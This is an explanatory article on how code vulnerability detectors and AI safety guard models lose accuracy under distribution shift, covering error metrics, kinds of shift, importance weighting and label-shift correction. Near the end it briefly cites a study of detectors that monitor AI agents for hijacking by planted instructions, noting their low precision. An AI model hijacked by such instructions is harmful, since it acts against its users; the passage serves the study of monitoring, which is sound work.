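# How classifiers of code and of AI outputs generalise to new populations

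## What changes when a classifier is moved to a new population?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "vulnerable" and "safe". In machine learning, a training procedure fits the classifier to examples labelled with their correct class, and people then use it on unlabelled cases. How well it performs on those cases depends on how closely they resemble the training examples. The *source population* is the distribution of cases from which the training examples came, and the *target population* is the distribution of cases on which people use the classifier. Distribution shift is a difference between these two distributions.

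This problem arises constantly with two kinds of classifier. Code detectors predict whether a function has a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), whether a program is malware, or whether a machine wrote the code. Safety classifiers, also called guard models, label prompts to a language model, or its answers, as acceptable or harmful.

*Cross-Domain Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vulnerability Detection on Open & Industry Data* (Mock, Forrer and Russo, 2025) tested whether a detector trained on public code would work on code from Würth Phoenix, a software company that maintains a business-management system of more than 2.2 million lines of PHP. The researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on source code, on functions from popular open-source PHP projects, open-source business software, or the company itself. Detectors trained on company code worked well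 there but did worse on open-source code. Training on open-source code helped detection on company code once the researchers removed some of the non-vulnerable functions from the training set. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) used a harder test, which paired each vulnerable C or C++ function with its repaired version and kept whole projects out of training. On those projects, a CodeBERT detector was right 51.7% of the time, where chance is 50%, and flagged 50.7% of the repaired functions as vulnerable.

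Safety classifiers are similarly uneven. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the same guard models on answers from ten language models. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Llama-Guard3 scored 91.2 on answers from Starling and 60.0 on answers from Llama 2. Since the guard model was the same in both tests, the gap comes from some difference in the answers.

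### What the classifier reads, and who supplies the label

X denotes the input and Y the label. For most vulnerability detectors, X is the text of a single function. It can also be compiled code, as in *ROMEO* (2021), which works on assembly language and adds the text of every function that the tested function refers to. For a guard model, X is either a prompt or an answer together with the prompt that led to it, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) treats these as two related tasks. Some safety classifiers use a language model's internal activations instead of the text. These are the numbers the model computes while processing the text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that updating the language model changes these numbers, so X can shift even when users type the same things as before.

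The label Y is often less simple than it looks, because its meaning depends on how it was assigned. Mock and colleagues took their labels from Semgrep and SonarQube, two rule-based static analysers that search code for suspicious patterns, so their detector learned to predict what the analysers would flag. They used the same versions and settings on all their code, which at least keeps the meaning of the label constant. *ROMEO* takes its labels from Juliet, an artificial test suite with deliberately planted flaws. Other datasets start from security patches and label every function a patch changed as vulnerable before the patch. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers rechecked 100 "vulnerable" functions from each of three popular datasets. The label was right for 39 of them in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul. Many of the rest had changed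 only because a fix elsewhere required it, for instance by adding a parameter.

The labels for safety classifiers come from human raters or from another language model applying a written policy. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used GPT-5-Nano as the judge and compared its labels with human labels on two datasets. Chance-corrected agreement was good, at 0.84 on one and 0.77 on the other, but a classifier could still look worse on a new dataset merely because a different person or model labelled it.

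### Counting the errors

Suppose a safety classifier flags 85% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on 2,000 answers from each of two language models. One model gives harmful answers 50% of the time, and the other does so 5% of the time.

| | Half harmful | One in twenty harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 850 | 85 |
| Harmful, missed | 150 | 15 |
| Harmless, flagged | 50 | 95 |
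| Harmless, passed | 950 | 1,805 |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| F1 | 89.5 | 60.7 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94.5% |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, 850 of 1,000 in the first column. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 50 of 1,000. Each is calculated within a single class, so neither depends on how large the classes are. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 850 of 900 in the first column and 85 of 180 in the second. It depends on both classes and falls sharply when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it falls too. *Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, rises between the two columns. It is nearly useless when one class is rare. In BigVul only 4.5% of functions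 are labelled "vulnerable", so a program that calls everything secure is 95.5% accurate, as Risse and colleagues note.

All of these numbers depend on a threshold, since most classifiers produce a score and someone chooses how high it must be to raise a flag. *AUROC* needs no threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Like recall, it does not depend on the relative sizes of the classes.

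A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of verdicts. Liu and colleagues regard an error above 10% as poor. None of the nine guard models they tested averaged below 10%, on prompts or on answers, and several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

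### Three kinds of shift

A population is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The joint probability of an input and a label can be split into two factors in two ways. One way multiplies the probability of the input by the probability of the label given that input. The other multiplies the probability of the label by the probability of the input given that label. The standard kinds of shift come from changing one of these factors.

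In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same, so any given input would still get the label it got before. The usual example for code is moving a vulnerability detector between projects. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) trained detectors on FFmpeg, a video library, and tested them on QEMU, a machine emulator. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was about 0.64 when training and test functions came from a random split and 0.43 to 0.44 across the two projects. Replacing the programmers' own names with neutral ones recovered 0.01 to 0.03 of that drop. The detectors had therefore relied a little on project vocabulary, one of the shortcuts (cues that predict the label only at the source) discussed in a later section, but most of the loss has some other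 cause. For model outputs, Liu and colleagues give the example of moderation tools that were trained on social media posts and now have to judge a chatbot's answers, where a threat still counts as a threat but the text around it is very different.

In *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same, so positive cases become more or less common while each class looks as it did before. The share of positive cases is the *base rate*, and in code it varies widely with how people built the dataset. Vulnerable functions make up 47.9% of Devign and 5.4% of DiverseVul. In Mock and colleagues' data, the base rate is about 24% in the popular open-source projects and about 10% in the company's code. These differences are only partly label shift, since the vulnerable functions surely differ in style as well. A cleaner example is a chatbot that moves from a public website, where many visitors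 try to provoke it, to an office, where few do. Harmful requests become rare, but those that remain could look just like the old ones.

In *concept shift* P(Y | X) changes, so the same input should get a different label. This can happen with code because the text of a function usually doesn't settle whether it is safe. Risse and colleagues describe a function from Google's TensorFlow Lite that divides by a parameter called num_splits. If some caller passes zero, the program crashes; if every caller checks the value first, there is no bug. All 151 functions that they confirmed as vulnerable needed this sort of outside information to be judged, and 82 of 90 functions labelled secure could have been vulnerable in another program. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower share, 99 of 138 vulnerable functions, using a language model as judge and showing it a summary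 of the known defect along with the code. The share probably depends on how strictly one defines "needed". On either count, a detector that reads one function at a time faces a concept shift whenever it is applied to a project that checks arguments differently.

For model outputs, the equivalent is a change of policy. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause that an assistant violates by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. They tested three classifiers on the same answers. Two of them, Llama-Guard3 and Beaver, had been trained to detect harmful content, and on one of the two datasets their recall was about twelve points lower on the new clause than on the clauses covered in their training. The third, WildGuard, whose training had covered such violations, caught 91% of them.

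The kinds of shift are easy to confuse. Llama-Guard3 has an F1 of 91.2 on Starling's answers and 60.0 on Llama 2's. A good part of that drop may be label shift, rather than covariate shift caused by Llama 2 writing in a way that the guard model handles badly. The classifier in the table above drops from 89.5 to 60.7 when only the base rate changes, with no change in how it treats harmful or harmless answers. Llama 2 refuses a great deal, so few of its answers are likely to be harmful, which would fit with at least seven of the nine guard models scoring lowest on its answers. F1 alone can't separate the two explanations, but recall and false positive rate for each language model could, because both would stay the same under pure label shift.

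### The two-style example

Averages can hide covariate shift just as well. Imagine a detector that errs on 5% of functions written in style A and on 30% of functions in style B. The source population is 90% style A, so the overall error is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

The target population has equal amounts of each:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

The error has more than doubled, although the detector and the two styles are unchanged. The detector was always bad at style B, but the source population contained too little of it to raise the total error much. The total would also rise to 17.5% if the mix stayed at 90/10 and the error on style A climbed from 5% to about 16%. The two cases call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires counting the errors for each style separately.

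Counting a classifier's errors on a new population requires labelled cases, and in deployment there are often none for a while. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) considers a safety classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%. The drop produces no error signal until somebody labels new cases, and periodic checks may find the problem only days or weeks later.

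### Which shift to expect

Both ways of splitting P(X, Y) are always valid, so the algebra alone gives no reason to expect one kind of shift over another. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that knowing what causes what does give such a reason. They assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If the causes become more or less frequent, there is then no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

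If the input produces the label, then P(Y | X) is the mechanism, and a change in P(X), called covariate shift, should not affect it. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a classifier may still need refitting even if P(Y | X) stays exactly the same, because training on finite data favours a simple rule that fits well where the source population has many cases and perhaps badly elsewhere.

Now suppose that the label produces the input. Their example is handwriting, where a person intends to write a 7 and the intention produces the image. Here P(X | Y) is the mechanism, so a change in how often people write 7s should leave the look of a 7 alone. That is label shift. P(Y | X), however, does move, by Bayes' rule:

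P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

An ambiguous handwritten digit is more likely to be a 7 where 7s are common. In the table, likewise, a flagged answer is harmful 94% of the time in one column and 47% in the other. So label shift, taken literally, also changes the probability of a label given the input. The term concept shift is therefore most useful for changes that the base rate doesn't explain.

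Schölkopf and colleagues say that the assumption about mechanisms is not a theorem, but they tested it indirectly. If P(X) holds no information about P(Y | X), extra unlabelled inputs should not help a learner when the input is the cause, and might help when it is the effect. In published results on regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets classed as anticausal (predicting a cause from its effect) and made no significant difference on the nine classed as causal. Schölkopf and colleagues classed the datasets themselves, and the number of datasets is small. Ten years later, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) still holds that a conditional should be expected to be stable only in the causal direction, and reports similar findings for language tasks.

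The causal direction depends on how the data were produced. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the text causes the label when an annotator labels existing text, but the label causes the text when the task is to identify who wrote it. By that rule, judging a chatbot's answer against a policy is causal prediction, while detecting machine-written code is anticausal because the language model that wrote the code comes before it. Malware detection is probably anticausal too, because the author intends harm before writing the program. Classifying prompts could be either, because a rater's verdict on the wording is an effect of the prompt, while the user's intention is a cause of it. A dataset that mixes the two kinds of label has no single direction, and *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends recording the direction when collecting the data.

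In vulnerability detection, P(Y | X) can differ between projects even though the prediction looks causal, since code determines whether a flaw exists. The flaw depends on the function together with its callers, but the detector takes only the function as input. Whatever is left out acts as noise in the mechanism, and if that noise differs from project to project, so does P(Y | X). Anticausal tasks, such as detecting machine-written code, have a similar weakness. A new generator changes what machine-written code looks like, so P(X | Y) changes and label shift no longer describes the difference between populations.

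### Overlap

In the two-style example, the source contained both styles, so one could estimate the error on each style from the source data alone. One could then weight those errors by the new mix of styles, which can be measured without vulnerability labels, and predict an overall error of 17.5%. The example satisfies *overlap*, the condition that every kind of input found in the target population also occurs in the source.

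Now suppose the target contains 40% style A, 40% style B and 20% of a style C that the source lacks. Styles A and B contribute 2 and 12 percentage points of error. Style C could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the total lies between 14% and 34%. More source data cannot narrow this range without a further assumption about how C resembles A or B. Importance weights, which correct for a changed mix by counting some training examples more heavily, have the same limit. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, define them as ratios of target to source probability, for use where the two populations share support. Style C has zero probability in the source, so computing its weight would mean dividing by zero.

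The overlap between two populations also limits how well a drop in performance can be explained afterwards. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the drop into parts due to more hard but familiar inputs, a changed relation between input and label, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. The effect of the changed relation can be measured only on inputs that occur in both populations. To find those inputs, they train a second classifier to predict which population an input came from, and treat an input as shared if the classifier cannot predict its population with confidence.

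That works with census records, one of their test cases, because people of the same age and occupation live in both West Virginia and Maryland. It is doubtful with code, because a function may run to hundreds of tokens and two projects seldom contain the same one. When they do, careful researchers remove the copy, as Ievtushenko and colleagues did, so that no test function repeats a training function. A classifier could probably tell FFmpeg from QEMU by the variable names. Chatbot answers are hardly better suited to it, because a model's phrasing can be very recognisable.

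Describing inputs more coarsely can restore overlap. For example, both projects contain C functions that copy data into a buffer. But the coarser the description, the less it determines the label, because some of those functions check the length and others don't, in proportions that vary by project. Covariate shift needs both overlap and a stable P(Y | X), and for code and text, a description that provides one tends not to provide the other.

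## Can reweighting the training data correct for a change in inputs?

The two-style example met two conditions, overlap and a stable P(Y | X). Where both hold, one can predict the target error and also train the classifier as if its labelled examples had come from the target population, using a method called importance weighting. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when this method helps.

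Training looks for a classifier f with a low average loss. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the verdict f(x) fits the label y, and in the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss over a whole population. If p stands for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target, the target risk is a sum over all inputs and labels:

Σ q(x) q(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

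Source labels provide information about p(y | x), not q(y | x). Covariate shift means that the two are equal, so one can replace the second with the first:

Σ q(x) p(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

The next step multiplies and divides by p(x). This is where overlap comes in, because p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is:

Σ p(x) p(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

The target risk equals an average over the source population, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x), where p and q are the source and target input densities. Labelled source examples, weighted this way, are therefore enough to estimate the target risk, and training can minimise that estimate without target labels.

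In the two-style example, the weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for style A and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for style B. The weighted source error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%, the same as the target error.

### When the weights change the result

Reweighting matters when a classifier must trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. Suppose only two rules are available. Rule 1 is the detector from the example, which errs on 5% of style A and 30% of style B. Rule 2 errs on 10% of style A and 15% of style B. Rule 1 has the lower error rate on the source population, 7.5% against 10.5%, so ordinary training picks it. On the target population, rule 1's error rate is 17.5% and rule 2's is 12.5%, so weighted training would pick rule 2.

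If we add a rule 3 that errs on 5% of style A and 15% of style B, it is at least as good as the others on each style. It is then the best choice for any mix of the two styles, so the weights no longer affect which rule is chosen.

Statisticians call a family of models well-specified if it contains the true P(Y | X), and misspecified if it doesn't. A straight line fitted to a curve is misspecified, so it must be wrong at some inputs, and the weights determine which. Shimodaira proved that, as the sample grows, the ratio q(x) / p(x) becomes the best weighting for a misspecified model, while equal weights are best for a well-specified one. For samples of moderate size, the best weighting falls in between. Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why a well-specified model doesn't need weights. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, the true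 P(Y | X) has the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore for any mixture of inputs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples. They bound how far the target risk of ordinary, unweighted training exceeds the best possible. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound is proportional to

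Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source examples and I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from the source and the target would determine the model's parameters. The trace is large when performance on the target depends on parameters about which the source data reveal little. No other method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Ge and colleagues add that modern models are so flexible that they are approximately well-specified, and conclude that weighting should not be the automatic response to covariate shift.

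That last step is doubtful for the classifiers discussed here. The theorem applies once the number of examples exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. CodeBERT has more than a hundred million parameters, and people often fine-tune such models on a few thousand code functions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the right rule, even though the model may well be able to represent it. Flexibility alone doesn't remove the need for weights either. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023) studied nonparametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data. They found that models that still cannot represent the true function need weights to approximate it best on the target.

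### What the weights cost in precision

A thousand source examples contain about 900 functions in style A and 100 in style B. After weighting, those 100 functions carry half of the total weight, so chance differences among them have a large influence. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360

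This is a rule of thumb, because it ignores how the losses vary. In the example, most errors occur in style B, where the weights are large. The weighted estimate of the 17.5% error rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, the same as one would get from only about 200 labelled functions from the target.

More generally, if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted average is at most E[w²] / n. Here E[w²] is the second moment of the weights over the source, which is 2.78 in the example. Dividing 1,000 by 2.78 gives 360 again. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved in 2010 that weighted training comes with guarantees as long as the second moment is finite, even if the weights have no upper limit.

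The second moment can grow quickly. If style B made up 1% of the source instead of 10%, its weight would be 50 and the second moment about 25, so 1,000 examples would be worth about 40. The second moment can even be infinite when overlap holds. If a feature follows a normal distribution around zero in both populations, every value is possible in both, but E[w²] is infinite when the target variance is at least twice the source variance. A few extreme source examples would then dominate any sample.

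Having many features makes this worse, because if the features are independent, the second moments of their weights multiply. If each of 100 features shifts slightly, with a second moment of 1.05, the total is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and a thousand examples are worth about eight. Many of these features, such as indentation or variable names in code, may have nothing to do with the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a shift in an irrelevant feature can raise the variance even with exact weights.

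A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives equal weights and 1 gives the full correction. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correction and variance, and combines models instead of relying on a single power. With a power of one half, the weights in the two-style example become 0.75 and 2.24. The effective sample size rises from 360 to 800, but the weighted sample is 75% style A and 25% style B, so it doesn't match the target. Its error rate would be 11.25%, compared with 17.5% for the target.

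### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for program code or chatbot answers, and estimating either one directly would be hopeless for texts of several hundred tokens. But the weights depend only on their ratio, which an ordinary classifier can estimate:

1. Collect equal numbers of source inputs and target inputs. They need no vulnerability or safety labels.
2. Mark each input with the population it came from.
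3. Train a classifier to predict the mark. Let c(x) be its probability that x came from the target.
4. Compute c(x) / (1 − c(x)) for each source example. With equal numbers from each population, Bayes' rule gives c(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so this fraction equals q(x) / p(x).
5. Train the vulnerability or safety classifier on the source examples with these weights.

In the two-style example, a perfect classifier in step 3 would give style A a probability of 0.357 and style B a probability of 0.833. Step 4 turns these into 0.56 and 5.

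When c(x) is close to 1, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.995 gives 199. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) states that there is no known unbiased way to estimate the weights. The estimate of the target risk is therefore also biased, although it can approach the true value as the data grow.

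The method fails completely if the classifier in step 3 separates the two populations perfectly. This happens easily with embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text. CodeBERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, which lets a linear classifier separate 769 typical points however they are labelled, even if the two groups are random halves of a single dataset of that size. Perfect separation of the training examples is therefore weak evidence that the populations don't overlap. If the classifier also separates examples it was not trained on, the populations probably do differ almost completely.

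In both cases c(x) is close to zero for every source example, and so is every weight. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 doesn't help, because their relative sizes are arbitrary. If the classifier gives two source examples log-odds of −10 and −20, the first gets 22,000 times the weight of the second. Further training can double both log-odds without changing any classification, which raises the ratio to 485 million. A few examples, more or less arbitrary ones, end up with nearly all the weight. The section on detecting a loss of accuracy describes a case of this in the embeddings of a safety classifier.

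Jiao and colleagues try to avoid the problem by estimating the weights in a smaller space. Their algorithm uses the source labels to learn a short representation of each input, estimates the weights from the representation with a classifier of the kind described above, and trains the final classifier on the weighted examples. If the inputs have p features and the representation has d, their upper bound on the excess target risk improves from roughly n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β describes how smooth the functions involved are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data if d = 10, but 2³⁸⁶ times as much if the bound depends on p and p = 768, which makes that bound useless. In experiments on six datasets, the full method had a higher mean accuracy than three variants of itself.

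The improved rate requires a representation that keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the label, but the algorithm learns the representation from source labels alone. If a project's naming habits happen to predict vulnerability in the source data, the representation may keep the names and discard something that matters in the target. P(Y | X) could then be stable for the full text but not for the representation. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and their general bound includes a term for it, but estimating that term would require labels from the target.

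### Do weights have any effect in deep networks?

Even correct weights may have no effect after long training. Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. This effect faded with further training, and for most ratios the results became indistinguishable from those without weighting.

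The differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine networks, which makes agreement more likely, but it is still striking given how extreme some of the weights were.

Earlier theory on linear classifiers explains this. If a classifier can fit every training example, the weights no longer affect which examples it gets wrong. Continued training with the usual cross-entropy loss then moves the boundary between the classes towards the maximum-margin position, as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on how often they occur. Giving an example a weight of 5 is like including it five times, so it doesn't change where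 the boundary ends up.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Discarding examples from one class had a lasting effect where weighting had none. This may be relevant to the gain that Mock and colleagues got from removing non-vulnerable functions.

Byrd and Lipton found the same fading in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. But the networks trained with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, and people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. A vulnerability detector or guard model with a similarly short training run would probably still be affected by the weights on its training examples.

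Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, accept the finding but attribute it to the loss function. Let z be the margin by which a classifier gets an example right. For large z, cross-entropy falls like e^(−z). A weight of 5 turns this into 5e^(−z), which is the same as reducing the margin by log 5, or about 1.6. This difference becomes negligible as training continues and margins grow into the hundreds. Wang and colleagues propose a loss that falls like a power of the margin, such as 1/z. A weight of 5 makes this 5/z, so the example needs five times the margin to reach the same loss as an unweighted one, however large the margins become.

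They proved that, on a simplified problem with classes of unequal size, their loss can bring a linear classifier's error down to zero as the data grow, while the maximum-margin classifier errs at least one time in eight if the imbalance is severe. The proof uses the cube of the ordinary weights. They then trained networks on cats and dogs in a ratio of 10:1 and tested them on equal numbers. The table gives the mean test accuracy over ten runs.

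| Training | Cross-entropy | Power-law loss |
|---|---|---|
| Past a perfect fit, no weights | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Past a perfect fit, ordinary weights | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Past a perfect fit, weights to the power 1.5 | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Stopped early, ordinary weights | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Stopped early, weights to the power 1.5 | 61.2% | 63.5% |

The weights improve results with the new loss, adding four points in their ordinary form and nearly seven in the stronger one. However, cross-entropy with ordinary weights does almost as well if training stops early. Early stopping also did well in a test on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the mix of men and women changed. Cross-entropy with ordinary weights and early stopping reached 84.9%, while the new loss with squared weights reached 82.7% after fitting the training data perfectly. Part of the benefit of early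 stopping may arise because Wang and colleagues picked the version of the network with the best weighted accuracy on validation data.

The identity at the start of this section also doesn't justify the stronger weights, because it holds only for q(x) / p(x) itself. The best power here was above 1, whereas the usual remedy for high variance is a power below 1. Anyone choosing a power therefore needs a way to test it, and without target labels that test must itself rely on weights.

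*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a different obstacle, a circular dependency between importance weights and features. Estimating good weights from raw pixels or text is too hard, so it requires good features. The obvious features to use are those the classifier itself learns, but learning them well requires good weights. Taking features from a network trained without importance weights doesn't fully solve this, because those features are biased towards the source data. The paper's method, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between estimating the weights and training the classifier. For each small batch of training data, it passes the batch and some target examples through the current network, chooses weights that make the batch's outputs or losses match those of the target examples, and updates the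 network with those weights.

One test used CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomly changed, and 1,000 correctly labelled images to represent the target. Accuracy was 44.3% with weights estimated from raw images, 76.4% with weights estimated once from the losses of a network trained without weights, and 80.4% with dynamic weights. A second test used a dataset of clothing images with some classes up to 100 times larger than others. The dynamic method scored 84.0% and unweighted training 83.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Training with the true weights scored 83.3%, so knowing them exactly brought no benefit, much as Byrd and Lipton would predict.

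Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, made the method fast enough for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. With 40% of the labels wrong, weighting raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.9%. Most of this gain probably comes from giving less weight to wrongly labelled images. Neither paper tests covariate shift, and both use labelled target examples, which importance weighting for covariate shift is not supposed to need.

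Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated Byrd and Lipton's main experiment with weight ratios from 128:1 to 1:128. The differently weighted networks converged after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the effect of weighting, but not when the training classes were unequal in size.

Vo and Truong also attempted the missing test of covariate shift. The network had to tell animals from vehicles, and the ratio of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks differed between training and testing. Weighted training, unweighted training and training without any shift all scored about 50.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Because the network failed even without a shift, the test can't show whether weighting corrects for one. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than Vo and Truong's suggestion that the classes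 were too varied, since such a network can normally tell a cat from a truck easily.

### Code and moderation data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on images that weighted examples by class. The BERT experiment is the closest to code or chatbot answers, but it also weighted by class, which the next section covers. Tests of input weights on vulnerability or moderation data are rare. A later section on shortcuts discusses reweighting in held-out-dataset tests, which keep a whole dataset out of training.

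For these classifiers, fading is probably the smaller problem, since early stopping and short fine-tuning both limit it. Estimating the weights is harder because embeddings easily separate two projects or two language models. A cruder option is to weight by a few known categories, such as the programming language of a function or the topic of a prompt, as the example does with style. The share of each category is easy to count, and one can calculate the effective sample size before training.

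Weighting the training data by category corrects only for a change in the mix of categories. If a safety classifier is trained on Starling's answers and applied to Llama 2's, weighting by topic would correct for a change in what users ask about, but not for Llama 2 refusing more often within each topic, which changes the probability that an answer on that topic is harmful.

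## What happens when only the share of harmful cases changes?

If Llama 2's answers differ from Starling's only in the share that is harmful, the change is label shift. This is an easier problem than covariate shift because only the new base rate is unknown, whereas correcting for covariate shift by importance weighting requires a weight for every input.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when only the share of harmful cases changes. The classifier's verdict depends only on the input, so if a class has the same distribution of inputs in both populations, the classifier flags the same share of it. The same is true of the classifier's scores, so AUROC doesn't change either.

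Precision does change. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The formula is easier to use with odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless cases. A flag multiplies the odds by R/F. With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, that factor is 18.

| Base rate | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 18 : 1 | 94.7% |
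| 10% | 1 : 9 | 2 : 1 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 2 : 11 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 : 999 | 2 : 111 | 1.8% |

For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% with no loss of recall.

A detector with a fairly good AUROC can therefore have very poor precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that search the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken over the agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. These figures imply that its recall was about four times its false positive rate, so its precision on a balanced test set would have been about 80%.

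### Correcting the scores

Many classifiers give a probability that the input is harmful. If that probability is calibrated for the source population, Bayes' rule splits its odds into two factors:

odds that x is harmful = π / (1 − π) × P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

Label shift leaves the second factor alone. To get the odds for the target population, one therefore multiplies the source odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

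target odds = source odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers gives an answer a score of 0.9, which is odds of harm of 9 to 1. If 1% of answers in the target population are harmful, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, a probability of 8.3%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for any number of classes. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with two classes of equal size and tested them on data where one class made up 10%. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. On medical records of diabetes, where one class made up 20% of the test cases, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3%.

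The correction can't improve the ranking of cases, because it multiplies all the odds by the same number. It also passes on any error in calibration. If only 70% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are harmful in the source population, the correction gives a probability of 8.3% in the target population, when the true probability is 2.3%. This is a real concern for guard models, which Liu and colleagues found to be overconfident.

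The alternative is to retrain with class weights, which here would be 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for harmful examples and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for harmless ones. But this requires another training run, and the weights' effect may fade in the way Byrd and Lipton described.

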